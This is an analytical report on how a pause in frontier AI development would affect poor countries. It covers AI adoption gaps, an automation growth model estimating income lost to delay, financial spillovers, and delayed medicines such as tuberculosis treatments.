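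OpenAI's figures look better for poor countries, but they mostly measure growth rather than the level of use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on an index of income, health and schooling. A country whose usage rate rises from 0.5% to 2% has quadrupled its use but is still far behind. The only data OpenAI publishes on levels is a ranking of countries by messages per person, which excludes its coding agent and its products for companies and schools (OpenAI). Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed most in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. None is a low-income or lower-middle-income country.

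### From using AI to producing more with it

Microsoft's data count anyone who tries a chatbot once as a user, so they are weak evidence of how much AI is used in production. For a closer measure, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen 2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses Anthropic's data from January 2025 to February 2026 to estimate how concentrated the value of AI use is in a few occupations in each country. Its index is close to 1.0 in developing economies, so a small group of professionals generates nearly all the value. High-income countries average 0.4 to 0.5, and in many of them the value is spreading to more occupations. Because the data cover only Claude, they may miss shopkeepers and farmers who use other tools.

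Users in poorer countries may also get less out of each session. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* measured how much computation the models spent on reasoning in the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users. The leading countries used three times as much per person as the lagging ones. The full gap may be larger, because the poorest countries probably have too few users to be in the sample.

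Much of the AI use in poorer countries is schoolwork. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) sorted early users' conversations by purpose and found that the share devoted to schooling fell as national income rose, while the share devoted to leisure increased. Schoolwork takes years to add to a country's output, even when the AI is available immediately. If AI helps a 15-year-old in Benin City learn English, it will add to Nigeria's output only once she starts work.

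### Falling prices and open-weight models

The price of a given AI ability falls over time, which helps shorten the wait. People who cannot afford a new model at launch may be able to afford the same ability later.

If a user can pay only 1/*k* of the launch price, and the price falls by a factor of *d* each year, the wait in years is

ln *k* / ln *d*

Suppose the price of an existing AI model falls tenfold a year. A clinic that can pay a hundredth of the launch price would wait two years for it. If a pause slowed the fall to threefold a year, the clinic would wait 4.2 years.

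Even free AI would be out of reach for many people, though, because they can't afford a device or data. Penda's clinics paid four cents per patient for AI advice, but in sub-Saharan Africa the cheapest internet-enabled device costs the poorest fifth of people about 99% of a month's income. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also cites the price of data packages as a reason for low internet use among people who could get online by phone.

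The second trend is the spread of open-weight models. They trail the best closed models, but a firm in Lagos can adapt them without the owner's permission. The smaller the gap, the sooner that firm can work with a model close to the frontier. The firm may still have to rent hardware, since the largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary laptop.

Whether these trends would survive a pause depends on its kind.

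| Measure | Falling prices | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to training above a threshold | Continue for existing abilities, probably more slowly | Could catch up with closed models, if their training runs fit under the threshold |
| Slower pace set by the leading firms | Continue, but each new ability starts its fall later | Catch up if Chinese developers do not slow down, and otherwise stay behind |
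| Ban on superintelligence | Continue | Continue up to the forbidden level |
| Halt to deployment as well | Stop mattering for any model that firms must withdraw | Existing copies still work, but no new ones come out |

Under a training halt, how far prices fall would depend largely on where governments set the threshold. Prices fall partly because new, small models match the scores of old, large ones. Developers could keep training small models under a high threshold, but under a very low one, only better engineering and cheaper chips would lower prices. A halt with a high threshold could even give people in poor countries open-weight models as good as the best closed ones.

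That outcome requires governments to allow new open-weight releases. They might not, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A pause that permitted training but banned the release of weights would do more damage in Lagos than in London, where more firms can afford closed models.

### Will AI spread like the mobile phone?

In much of sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than one adult in fifty ever had a landline. Mobile phones then reached about half the region's adults within two decades. In Kenya, mobile money, which people send and receive by phone, lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty. Optimists expect AI to spread the way mobile phones did.

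Sceptics reply that the mobile phone succeeded because it removed the need to lay copper wire to every house. AI doesn't replace cables or power lines, and it works only where people already have electricity, a device, a connection and enough skill to judge the answers. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. About 13% of the region's people have no mobile broadband coverage, and another 60% have coverage but don't use it.

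Firms must also be able to change how they work. In a randomised experiment with Indian textile firms, free consulting raised productivity by 17%. Most firms had never adopted the same practices on their own, although anyone could have learned them. A chatbot can recommend a better way to track stock, but a manager still has to make the staff follow it. The Kenyan trial of business advice supports this, since only the stronger businesses benefited.

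The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* finds that AI is spreading faster in developing countries than earlier technologies did because it runs on existing devices, cheap open-source tools are available, and users can easily switch providers. The heavy computing happens in data centres elsewhere, so a village needs only enough power to charge a phone. But the same report finds that people in developing countries use AI less often and less effectively than people in rich ones, which is the pattern Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies.

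Another reply is that better AI will need less skill and less reorganisation. A farmer who can't read could talk to it, and an agent that does the bookkeeping itself requires less from a shopkeeper than one that gives advice. This is plausible, and if it is right, frontier progress would remove some of the obstacles that the sceptics consider local, though people would still need a phone and a signal.

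Some optimists also expect demand for AI to attract money for power lines and networks. But electricity has been useful for 140 years, and those 600 million people still don't have it. An investor who pays for one missing piece earns little until the others are in place.

### The frontier or conditions at home?

Microsoft estimates that 65.7% of people in the South use the internet and 48.2% have basic digital skills, compared with 90.1% and 70.1% in the North. AI users make up 32% of the digitally skilled in the South and 39% in the North. If the South had the North's level of skills and the same 32% used AI, its overall rate of AI use would rise from 15.4% to 22.4%, closing 7 of the 12.1 points between the two groups in early 2026. This rough calculation is only suggestive, because Microsoft uses internet access to produce its estimates, so some of the link between access and AI use is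 built in.

A country's mix of jobs also matters. Office and professional work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, according to Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*. They found that this share and a country's income together predict its AI use well. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) compared Claude use in 101 countries with the amount of work that people there could hand to AI agents, and found a correlation of 0.86. Middle-income countries use Claude no less than their mix of jobs would suggest, and low-income countries use it somewhat more. Anthropic's models also rated which jobs suit AI, which may inflate the correlation.

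The share of users in the South rose by about 3 points between early 2025 and mid-2026, while models improved and prices fell. If the price of a given ability fell tenfold a year, for example, it dropped by more than nine-tenths over that time. Use should have risen much more if the frontier were the main limit.

The best evidence on the other side comes from improvements in language support. The share of people using AI in South Korea rose by about 5 percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Microsoft thinks better language support also helped several poorer Asian countries. In Laos, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Cambodia, the share of people using AI grew by 25% to 31% in under a year, compared with 18% for the Global South as a whole. Other things changed at the same time, but a frontier model that works well in a new language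 can matter to people who already have phones and internet connections.

On this evidence, conditions at home limit how much most people in low-income countries benefit from AI. Advances in frontier models matter more to the connected minority, such as programmers in Nairobi, and to people whose language current models handle badly. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), which uses an IMF model of the world economy, similarly concludes that better preparation and access would narrow the gap in income gains between rich and poor countries but probably not close it.

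The balance also depends on how long the pause lasts. Let *F* be the year a useful, affordable new model would appear without a pause, and *H* the year a particular person has the electricity, device, connection and skills to use it. That person starts using it in the later of the two years. A pause of *T* years moves *F* to *F* + *T*.

Suppose a village will get a good connection in 2031 and a new model is due in 2027. A one-year pause would not delay the village's access, because the model would still arrive three years before the connection. A ten-year pause would move the model to 2037, so the village would wait six more years. A programmer in Nairobi who is ready to use the model today would wait one more year under the one-year pause and ten under the ten-year pause.

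## How much income would a delay cost poor countries?

The income a country loses by waiting for AI depends on how much AI would have added to its growth. Most mainstream economists expect tenths of a percentage point a year, while others expect machines to take over nearly all work and growth to pass 10% a year. The model in Latham-Proença's *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026) is meant to show how much poor countries lose by adopting AI later than rich ones, but it can also estimate the income lost to a delay under either view. The paper accompanies *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post by Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder where Rafael Latham-Proença makes grants for faster growth in poor countries.

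The model covers low- and middle-income countries except China, which it counts among the leading economies. The countries covered have 5.4 billion people, with an average income of about $4,200 a year. They include upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil and Mexico, as well as poorer ones.

### How the model works

In this model, an economy is a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. Firms give each task to a person or a machine (software or a robot), whichever does it more cheaply. Machine costs fall steadily, so firms automate the easy tasks first. The share of tasks automated rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when only the hardest tasks remain. Latham-Proença guesses that this takes 15 years in the leading economies. Research and software might need only a few years, but factories, power supply and regulation would need roughly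 another decade.

Automation raises growth because machines can help produce more machines. If *f* is the share of tasks that machines do, *K* the stock of machines and *L* the number of workers, output is

*Y* = (*K* / *f*)^*f* × (*L* / (1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

As long as people still do some of the tasks, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are too few people to do those tasks. As *f* approaches 1, this bottleneck disappears and output grows as fast as the stock of machines.

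The model's growth rate under full automation, 18% a year, comes from a 2024 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their example, a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, 56% of all output goes into new machines, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines therefore grows by 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18% a year. The leading economies start at 2%, so the full boost to growth, *B*, is 16 percentage points. Growth has reached only 7.7% when half of the human tasks are automated, so most of the boost comes after that point.

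Poor countries follow the same path, but later. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. An employer in Seattle who uses it to replace a worker costing $65,000 saves $15,000, while an employer in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, who uses it to replace a worker costing $2,000 loses $48,000. Wages overstate the difference, because the worker in Seattle usually gets more done. Expensive credit, unreliable electricity and a shortage of engineers make machines even less attractive in poor countries.

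Let *R* be a poor country's cost disadvantage, meaning how many times less favourable its ratio of machine costs to labour costs is than the ratio in the leading economies. If machine costs halve every *h* years, the country trails by

*D* = *h* × log₂(*R*)

With *R* = 10 and *h* = 3, costs must halve about 3.3 times, which takes about 10 years, before machines pay off in the poor country too. The historical lags for computers and mobile phones suggest a similar figure.

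A fixed lag in years becomes a growing gap in income when growth speeds up, much as the distance between two cyclists grows when the leader starts downhill first. Once both countries have the full boost, the lag has multiplied the income gap between them by

*e*^(*B* × *D*)

With *B* = 16 points and *D* = 10 years, the income ratio grows by a factor of *e*^1.6, or 4.95. Income per person in Mali is now about a twenty-fifth of Britain's. If the two countries' growth were otherwise equal, Britain's income per person would end up about 124 times Mali's. Mali would still be far richer than it is now, since it eventually gets the same boost.

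### The cost of a one-year delay

The fivefold gap is the cost of a ten-year lag, and a pause would not change it if the lag stayed the same. Latham-Proença does not calculate what a pause would cost, so the pause figures below are new calculations using the model's equations.

Suppose a pause delays the whole process by a year everywhere, starting just before automation takes off. Every country then gets each increase in growth a year later than it would have. Once the boost is complete, a delay of *P* years leaves income below the no-pause path by

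1 − *e*^(−*B* × *P*)

For one year, that is 15%. Rich and poor countries lose the same percentage, but the poor ones lose it ten years later.

| Years after automation would have taken off | Income lost in leading economies | Income lost in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 9% | 0% |
| 15 | 15% | 2% |
| 20 | 15% | 9% |
| 25 | 15% | 15% |

For the first ten years, the pause would narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, because only the rich countries would have had a boost from AI in that time. After 25 years, average income in the poorer countries would be about $18,600 instead of $21,800, which is still more than four times today's $4,200.

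The loss grows quickly with the length of the delay. Six months would cost 8%, two years 27% and ten years 80%.

These percentages overstate the cost of most proposed pauses. Firms could still install existing AI, build power lines and make cheaper robots while training was halted, so a one-year pause would probably delay automation by less than a year. If machine costs fell half as fast as usual during that year, the delay would be six months.

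Coefficient Giving estimates that each year of faster adoption would be worth $42.6 trillion to the poorer countries in today's money, more than a third of the world's annual output. A one-year pause would cost them somewhat less than that within the model's 25-year window, because the estimate compares a lag of nine years with one of ten, whereas a pause would lengthen the lag from ten years to eleven. Coefficient Giving also describes a year of faster adoption as equivalent to saving 115 million lives, but that figure is a way of valuing the extra income, since the model does not include deaths.

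The losses come late, so their present value depends heavily on the discount rate, which is how much a calculation marks down future money each year. The model discounts money at 4% a year, so a dollar lost 25 years from now counts as about 37 cents.

### If the lag changes too

Poor countries would lose nothing in this model if their lag shrank by a year during a one-year pause. For that to happen, *R* would have to fall from 10 to about 7.9, which means machines would have to become about a fifth cheaper relative to local labour, on top of the fall in costs that every country gets. Cheaper credit, steadier electricity and lower tariffs on equipment would all help.

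However, a country could make the same improvements without a pause, and it would then gain a year instead of breaking even. These improvements offset the cost of the pause only if the pause causes them, for example by leading lenders to move money from American data centres to African power lines.

The lag could also grow if credit became more expensive during the pause. If that raised *R* to 12.6, poor countries would lose two years instead of one.

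A lasting slowdown in the fall of machine costs would do more harm than either. If costs halved every four years instead of every three, the lag would grow from about 10 years to about 13, and the takeoff in the leading economies would take 20 years instead of 15. Once every country had the full boost, incomes would be about 37% below the original path in the leading economies and about 63% below it in the poorer countries. By then, the lag would have widened the income gap more than eightfold instead of fivefold.

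A pause therefore costs rich and poor countries the same share of income if developers resume at their old speed afterwards, but a permanently slower pace costs poor countries a larger share. Dario Amodei's proposal to gain a year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would be closer to a temporary pause, if the rules didn't also slow every later improvement.

### Smaller forecasts

The estimates so far assume that machines eventually do every task. If they take over only half of the tasks that people do today, the boost to growth is 5.7 percentage points instead of 16. A one-year delay then costs 5.5% of income, and the ten-year lag multiplies the income gap by 1.8.

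Official forecasts are far lower. Coefficient Giving cites a high-adoption scenario from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in which AI adds a total of about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years. If that gain were spread evenly over the decade, a one-year delay would leave incomes about 0.4% lower for most of it. A person living on $1,000 a year would have about $4 a year less. If AI added nothing further after the ten years, the loss would disappear in the eleventh year, when delayed incomes caught up.

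The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth* (2026) sets out three global scenarios. In the first, AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, the midpoint of published estimates. In the second, it adds 1 point. In the third, productivity everywhere grows as fast as it did in the best decade on record for any economy, about 1.9 points above the baseline.

| Forecast | Boost to annual growth | Income lost from a one-year delay | Income gap from a ten-year lag |
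|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 16 points | 15% | 4.95 times |
| Three-quarters of human tasks automated | 10.1 points | 10% | 2.7 times |
| Half of human tasks automated | 5.7 points | 5.5% | 1.8 times |
| World Bank, transformative scenario | 1.9 points | 1.9% | 1.2 times |
| World Bank, midpoint of estimates | 0.6 points | 0.6% | 1.06 times |
| IMF, high adoption in sub-Saharan Africa | 0.4 points | 0.4% | 1.04 times |

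The estimated cost of the same one-year delay is nearly 40 times larger in the top row than in the bottom row. People who disagree about what a pause would cost poor countries therefore probably disagree about how much AI will raise growth.

Even the World Bank's lower scenarios may overstate how much poor countries would gain from AI, because they assume the same productivity gain everywhere. The few studies of developing economies mostly find much smaller gains there than in rich ones. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies involve work that AI could affect, compared with 26% in low-income countries. AI can help some workers in poorer countries, and it raised the productivity of customer-support agents in the Philippines by 15% on average, but few people in Malawi do that kind of work.

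### How far to trust the assumptions

The 16-point boost in the top row would have no precedent. It would be about 18 times the boost from electrification, which added about 0.9 points a year to productivity growth in Europe, according to the World Bank. That took decades because manufacturers had to redesign their factories around electricity.

Latham-Proença treats full automation as a scenario and does not estimate how likely it is. It could happen if machines that build machines, and AI that does research, removed the limits that held back electricity. In that case 18% might even be too low. If growth reached 30%, a one-year delay would cost 24% of income. But land, energy and raw materials could run short however good the machines became. The economist Alex Imas adds that as standard goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their money on things they want from another human, such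 as care, teaching and live performance. That would keep part of the economy growing slowly even if machines could technically do everything.

AI's progress in software and research makes the first few years of the 15-year takeoff easier to believe. The remaining decade depends on robots, and Coefficient Giving concedes that its argument becomes much less important unless machines can also do most physical work, from cooking to construction. If they can't, rich countries would automate their offices and grow richer but still need people to make physical goods, and poor countries have many young workers who could make them. A pause would then delay the growth in demand for poor countries' exports. That loss can't be estimated from the model because it doesn't include trade.

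The assumption of a constant lag is also doubtful. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, objected that many poor countries never completed earlier transitions. Much of the world has still not fully adopted electricity or learned to use computers effectively, and the few countries that did catch up mostly began with low-wage exports, which AI might now automate. The post accepts that this assumption is probably too optimistic.

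Andersen's objection, if correct, implies a worse outlook for poor countries but a smaller loss from a pause. If machines never do more than half of the human tasks in Mali, its boost is 5.7 points and a one-year delay costs it 5.5% of income instead of 15%. The gap between Mali and the leading economies would keep growing every year, with or without the pause.

The formula also assumes that cheaper machines can overcome any obstacle. But a factory without electricity can't use a robot at any price, so a short pause may cost it nothing. The model counts each year of a pause as a full year of delay, so it probably overstates the cost to the poorest countries, where such obstacles are most common.

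This estimate might understate the cost, because better AI could shorten the lag by replacing scarce expertise. A Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough engineers might be able to run with an AI model's help, and a pause would postpone that help. Coefficient Giving considers this a reason for hope, but doubts that it would outweigh expensive capital, low wages and poor infrastructure.

### A sudden stop in AI investment

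In the model, the losses take a decade to reach poor countries, but a pause could hurt them much sooner if it stopped investment in AI.

Much of the world economy now depends on that investment. In October 2026 the IMF forecast global growth of 3.1% for the year, despite a war in the Middle East that had pushed oil above $100 a barrel. The forecast already assumes that demand for AI will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, so even if only those two countries agreed to pause, most of the orders could disappear.

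Countries that export AI hardware would lose income first. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF raised its forecasts most for countries that supply AI equipment, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier. But South Korea is a high-income country, and the other three were upper-middle-income in the World Bank's July 2025 list. Among lower-middle-income countries, Vietnam and the Philippines have the most to lose, since both have large electronics industries.

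Most low-income countries have no such exports. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) explains that many import their energy and have little connection to the AI boom, so they are paying more for fuel without selling anything to data centres. The main exceptions are copper exporters such as Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, though power grids, buildings and vehicles would still need plenty of copper if data centre construction stopped.

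In the IMF's worst scenario for the AI boom, AI disappoints or earns its developers much less than they expected, and investors lose confidence. American investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. Global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower, and both rich and poor countries are worse off, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Wall Street Journal report. The IMF stresses that this is not a forecast. In January it had described a milder correction that would take about 0.4 percentage points off growth, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*.

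Neither scenario involves a pause, which could be milder than a collapse in some ways and harsher in others. Investors in a collapse decide that AI will never earn what they had hoped, while in a pause they would expect much of the income to come later, and firms would still need data centres to run existing models. However, a government order could stop some projects overnight, whereas disappointed investors usually withdraw over months.

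#### Shares and credit

Investors in AI are already nervous. Chip makers' shares fell in the week of the IMF's October meetings in Bangkok on worries about borrowing costs and whether AI labs can make a profit, 凤凰网 reports. Bonds of companies that supply AI infrastructure, such as CoreWeave, fell too, and two Australian data-centre companies suspended plans to sell shares to the public, citing volatile markets. A binding pause would postpone some of the income investors are counting on, giving them another reason to doubt the labs' profits.

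Falling share prices could turn into a credit problem because AI firms finance one another. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) counts 14 such deals since 2023, involving about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If a pause prevented one firm from buying the computing power it had promised to buy, its supplier would earn less, and the supplier's debts would become riskier.

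A poor country with no AI firms could still find it harder to borrow, because frightened investors sell poor governments' bonds along with other risky assets. Foreign investment funds and other non-bank investors in emerging markets respond more strongly to global risk than local investors do, according to the IMF's April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*. Developing economies are also less protected than before, because recent shocks have used up some of their reserves. Many must soon replace old loans with new ones while aid and other foreign finance are falling, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, warned in Nukta's *IMF's Georgieva warns global growth remains vulnerable despite stronger 2026 outlook*. A government in that position could have to cut spending on clinics and schools if it were unable to borrow for even a few months.

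Other effects would benefit poor countries. AI firms compete with everyone else for the world's savings. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American spending on data centres and related infrastructure will exceed $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, an average of 3.6% of the country's output. If much of this spending stopped, interest rates on safe government bonds would probably fall. A weaker dollar would make dollar debts cheaper to repay, and a weaker world economy would use less oil, which would help countries that import it.

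Poor countries' borrowing costs could rise or fall, depending on how much more lenders charged for risk. If safe interest rates fell by one percentage point and lenders charged three points more for risk, a poor government would pay two points more. If governments announced a gradual slowdown in advance, the extra charge might be small enough for borrowing to become cheaper. In another IMF scenario, the AI boom continues but suppliers can't keep up, and inflation and interest rates rise for a while. Poor borrowers can therefore lose from too much AI investment as well as from its sudden end.

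Under modest growth forecasts, this short-run danger is greater than the cost of the delay itself. If a poor country's growth fell by 1.3 points for a year and then returned to its usual rate, with no catch-up, its income would stay about 1.3% below its earlier path. That loss would come within a year or two and is roughly three times the 0.4% that a one-year delay would cost under the IMF's forecast for sub-Saharan Africa. Under full automation, the delay would cost 15% of income, but only after 25 years.

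## How many lives could later medicines cost, and where?

A delay could lead to deaths as well as lost income, because people would die waiting for any cure that AI would have helped scientists find sooner. Many of them would be in poorer countries. Africa has 95% of the world's malaria deaths (allAfrica, 2026). Thirty countries, nearly all of them poor or middle-income, had 88% of new tuberculosis cases in 2025, according to *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降* (Wang, 2026).

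### The argument for hurrying

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them, argues the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everybody, launching it raises life expectancy when

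(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. But the calculation counts only people alive today, and it compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best choice is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. In many cases he would develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

Bostrom thinks the poor and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than other people, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. People in poor countries are younger on average, which gives them more time to wait, but he finds that their lower life expectancy outweighs this.

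Others accept the benefits but disagree about whether to speed up AI. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, wants faster progress largely for the sake of people alive now. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. *The costs of caution* describes how AI could do the work of hundreds of millions of medical researchers, but favours slowing down because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe is too high.

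In Bostrom's model, everyone's risk of death falls as soon as the launch succeeds. A commenter on *The costs of caution* doubted that the poor would benefit like this, since many of them already die of curable diseases. How much a pause would harm the poor therefore depends on what happens between a medicine's discovery and its arrival at a clinic.

### What AI speeds up

| Stage | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
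|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finding a target in the body and designing a molecule | Laboratory and animal tests |
| Trials | Choosing patients and analysing results | Waiting to see whether patients recover |
| Approval | Preparing and checking documents | Separate decisions by many national regulators |
| Price | Finding cheaper ways to make the drug | Patents, negotiations and donors' budgets |
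| Delivery | Forecasting demand and reading scans | Hiring nurses, and getting supplies to clinics |

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best example of faster discovery. *AI Meets IPF* describes it as the first drug to show promise in a mid-stage trial after AI found both the target and the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20.

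*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Insilico announced Phase 3, the final stage of testing, in July 2026. The company gave the first patient a dose on 9 September, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Discovery would then have taken a year and a half of the roughly ten years to approval.

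AI could also save time by picking drugs less likely to fail. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of AI-discovered drugs up to 2023. Between 80% and 90% passed the first phase, which is better than usual, but about 40% passed the second, which is ordinary. Only ten drugs had completed the second phase, so that figure could easily change.

Work on infections is at an earlier stage. In August 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had used AI to generate more than 36 million possible compounds. Two of the antibiotics they developed worked in mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. For malaria, Oxford researchers used AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to study a parasite protein for a possible vaccine. AI already helps clinics read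 chest X-rays for tuberculosis, but it has yet to produce an approved drug for either tuberculosis or malaria.

A halt to frontier training might not delay much of this work. AlphaFold and similar programs need far less compute than the largest chatbots, so most proposed thresholds would not cover them. Frontier models may matter more in future if they can plan experiments and run much of a laboratory's research. A pause could also cover specialised biology models, because a system that designs treatments might help someone design a dangerous virus.

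#### Who pays for the research

Cheaper discovery doesn't by itself give companies a reason to work on diseases of the poor. In *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), Rethink Priorities estimates that neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. It expects AI drug discovery to keep favouring profitable diseases unless governments or donors pay for work on other diseases.

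A lack of funding can delay a promising medicine for years, as it did with a tuberculosis vaccine called M72/AS01E. In 2018, researchers reported that the vaccine had prevented about half of cases in a mid-stage trial of adults who already carried the infection. The final trial began more than five years later, in March 2024. The search for someone to pay for the trial and run it caused most of the delay, so better AI in 2019 would have done little to shorten it. WHO's *TB research and innovation* (2025) concludes that countries can reach their 2035 tuberculosis targets only with major breakthroughs such as a new vaccine.

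### How late medicines reach poor countries

Vincent Ahonkhai and colleagues found in 2016 that medicines typically got final approval in sub-Saharan Africa four to seven years after their makers first applied to a regulator in a rich country, and wide use took even longer.

| Medicine | First approval or use in a rich country | Use in poorer countries | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination treatment for HIV | 1996 | Half of all people with HIV, most of whom live in Africa, by about 2016 | 20 years |
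| Hepatitis B vaccine | 1981 | Most African infants by the late 2000s | More than 25 years |
| HPV vaccine, against cervical cancer | 2006 | National programmes began in Rwanda in 2011, and in Nigeria and Bangladesh in 2023 | 5 to 17 years |
| COVID-19 vaccines | December 2020 | Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had a dose by the end of 2021, against more than 70% in high-income ones | More than a year |

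Some rows in the table show when programmes started and others show when coverage became wide, so they aren't strictly comparable. But science wasn't the main obstacle in any of them. HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 a year in 2000. The Indian manufacturer Cipla offered it for $350 in 2001, and large donor programmes followed. AIDS deaths still didn't peak until 2004, at about 2 million, eight years after doctors in rich countries began using drugs that could have prevented most of them.

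COVID-19 vaccines reached Ghana less than three months after Britain's first injection, but rich countries had bought most of the early supply. Delays can also happen when rich countries aren't competing for the product. European regulators gave the first malaria vaccine a favourable opinion in 2015, but the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for pilot programmes and did not recommend wide use until October 2021.

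Some recent delays have been much shorter. In June 2025, American regulators approved lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months. Zambia and Eswatini received their first doses that November, because donors and the manufacturer had agreed on supplies in advance. The shipments were small, but they reached Africa years sooner than the first HIV drugs had.

### A worked example: tuberculosis

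Tuberculosis killed an estimated 1.13 million people in 2025, 23% of them in India, according to EconoTimes' *India Meets WHO TB Death-Reduction Goal Five Years Late* (2026). Suppose AI helps scientists discover a medicine in 2030 that could prevent 30% of these deaths, trials and approval take until 2038, and the medicine takes another ten years to reach most patients. These dates and the 30% are assumptions chosen to show how the delays compare.

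If tuberculosis deaths stayed at their 2025 level, each year of delay would lead to 339,000 more deaths. But Wang reports that tuberculosis deaths fell by 35% between 2015 and 2025. If they keep falling at that rate, about 420,000 people will die of the disease in 2048, and the medicine could save 126,000 of them.

| Delay | Lives lost |
|---|---|
| Pause that delays discovery by one year | 126,000 |
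| Pause that delays discovery by two years | 246,000 |
| Pause that delays discovery by ten years | 1.0 million |
| Ten years between approval and wide use | 1.6 million |

The delivery delay causes almost 13 times as many deaths as a one-year pause would. Halving the delay would save about 720,000 people, nearly six times as many as would die because of the pause. But the pause would still lead to 126,000 deaths from one disease, which is a terrible loss, and about 29,000 of them would be in India if its share of deaths stayed the same.

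A pause would also delay many medicines at once. If AI would have produced ten equally useful medicines, a one-year pause would cause ten times as many deaths as delaying one of them. Deaths from the ten-year delivery delay would also rise tenfold.

Advocates of faster progress reply that advanced AI could shorten the later stages too. One suggests, in the discussion under *The costs of caution*, that AI might find ways to test drugs without human trials, or direct the workers who make and distribute them. If AI halved the delivery delay in the tuberculosis example, the medicine would arrive in 2043 without a pause and in 2044 with one. The pause would then result in 156,000 additional deaths instead of 126,000, because more people would still be dying of tuberculosis in the earlier year. The number would rise much more if AI found a treatment that prevented nearly all deaths from the disease.

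The 30% may be too high for a new pill. Doctors can already cure most tuberculosis, and timely treatment has saved about 86 million lives since 2000. Many of the people who still die are never diagnosed, or can't get or finish the treatment. A slightly better version of the current drugs wouldn't help most of them, but a vaccine or a single-dose cure could help some.

### Golden Rice and the cost of caution

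Critics of precaution often point to Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified (GM) to produce beta-carotene in its grain, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Researchers had a prototype in 1999, but as of 2026 no country grows the rice commercially.

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) gives the best-known estimate, that India lost about 1.4 million life-years to a ten-year delay in introducing Golden Rice. This figure counts years of healthy life lost to illness as well as death, so it does not mean 1.4 million deaths.

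The Golden Rice estimate starts from an earlier study's finding that India loses about 2.3 million healthy years annually to vitamin A deficiency. In that study's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of them, or 9%. Over ten years that is 2.04 million, or 1.4 million after discounting future benefits at 3% a year. The estimate assumes that farmers could have started planting in 2002 and spreads the benefit evenly over time. But farmers would have taken years to adopt the seed, so many of the losses would have come after 2012.

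Wesseler and Zilberman also asked why a government would reject such a cheap way to save lives. They inferred that India behaved as if approval carried a hidden cost of at least $199 million a year, and took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

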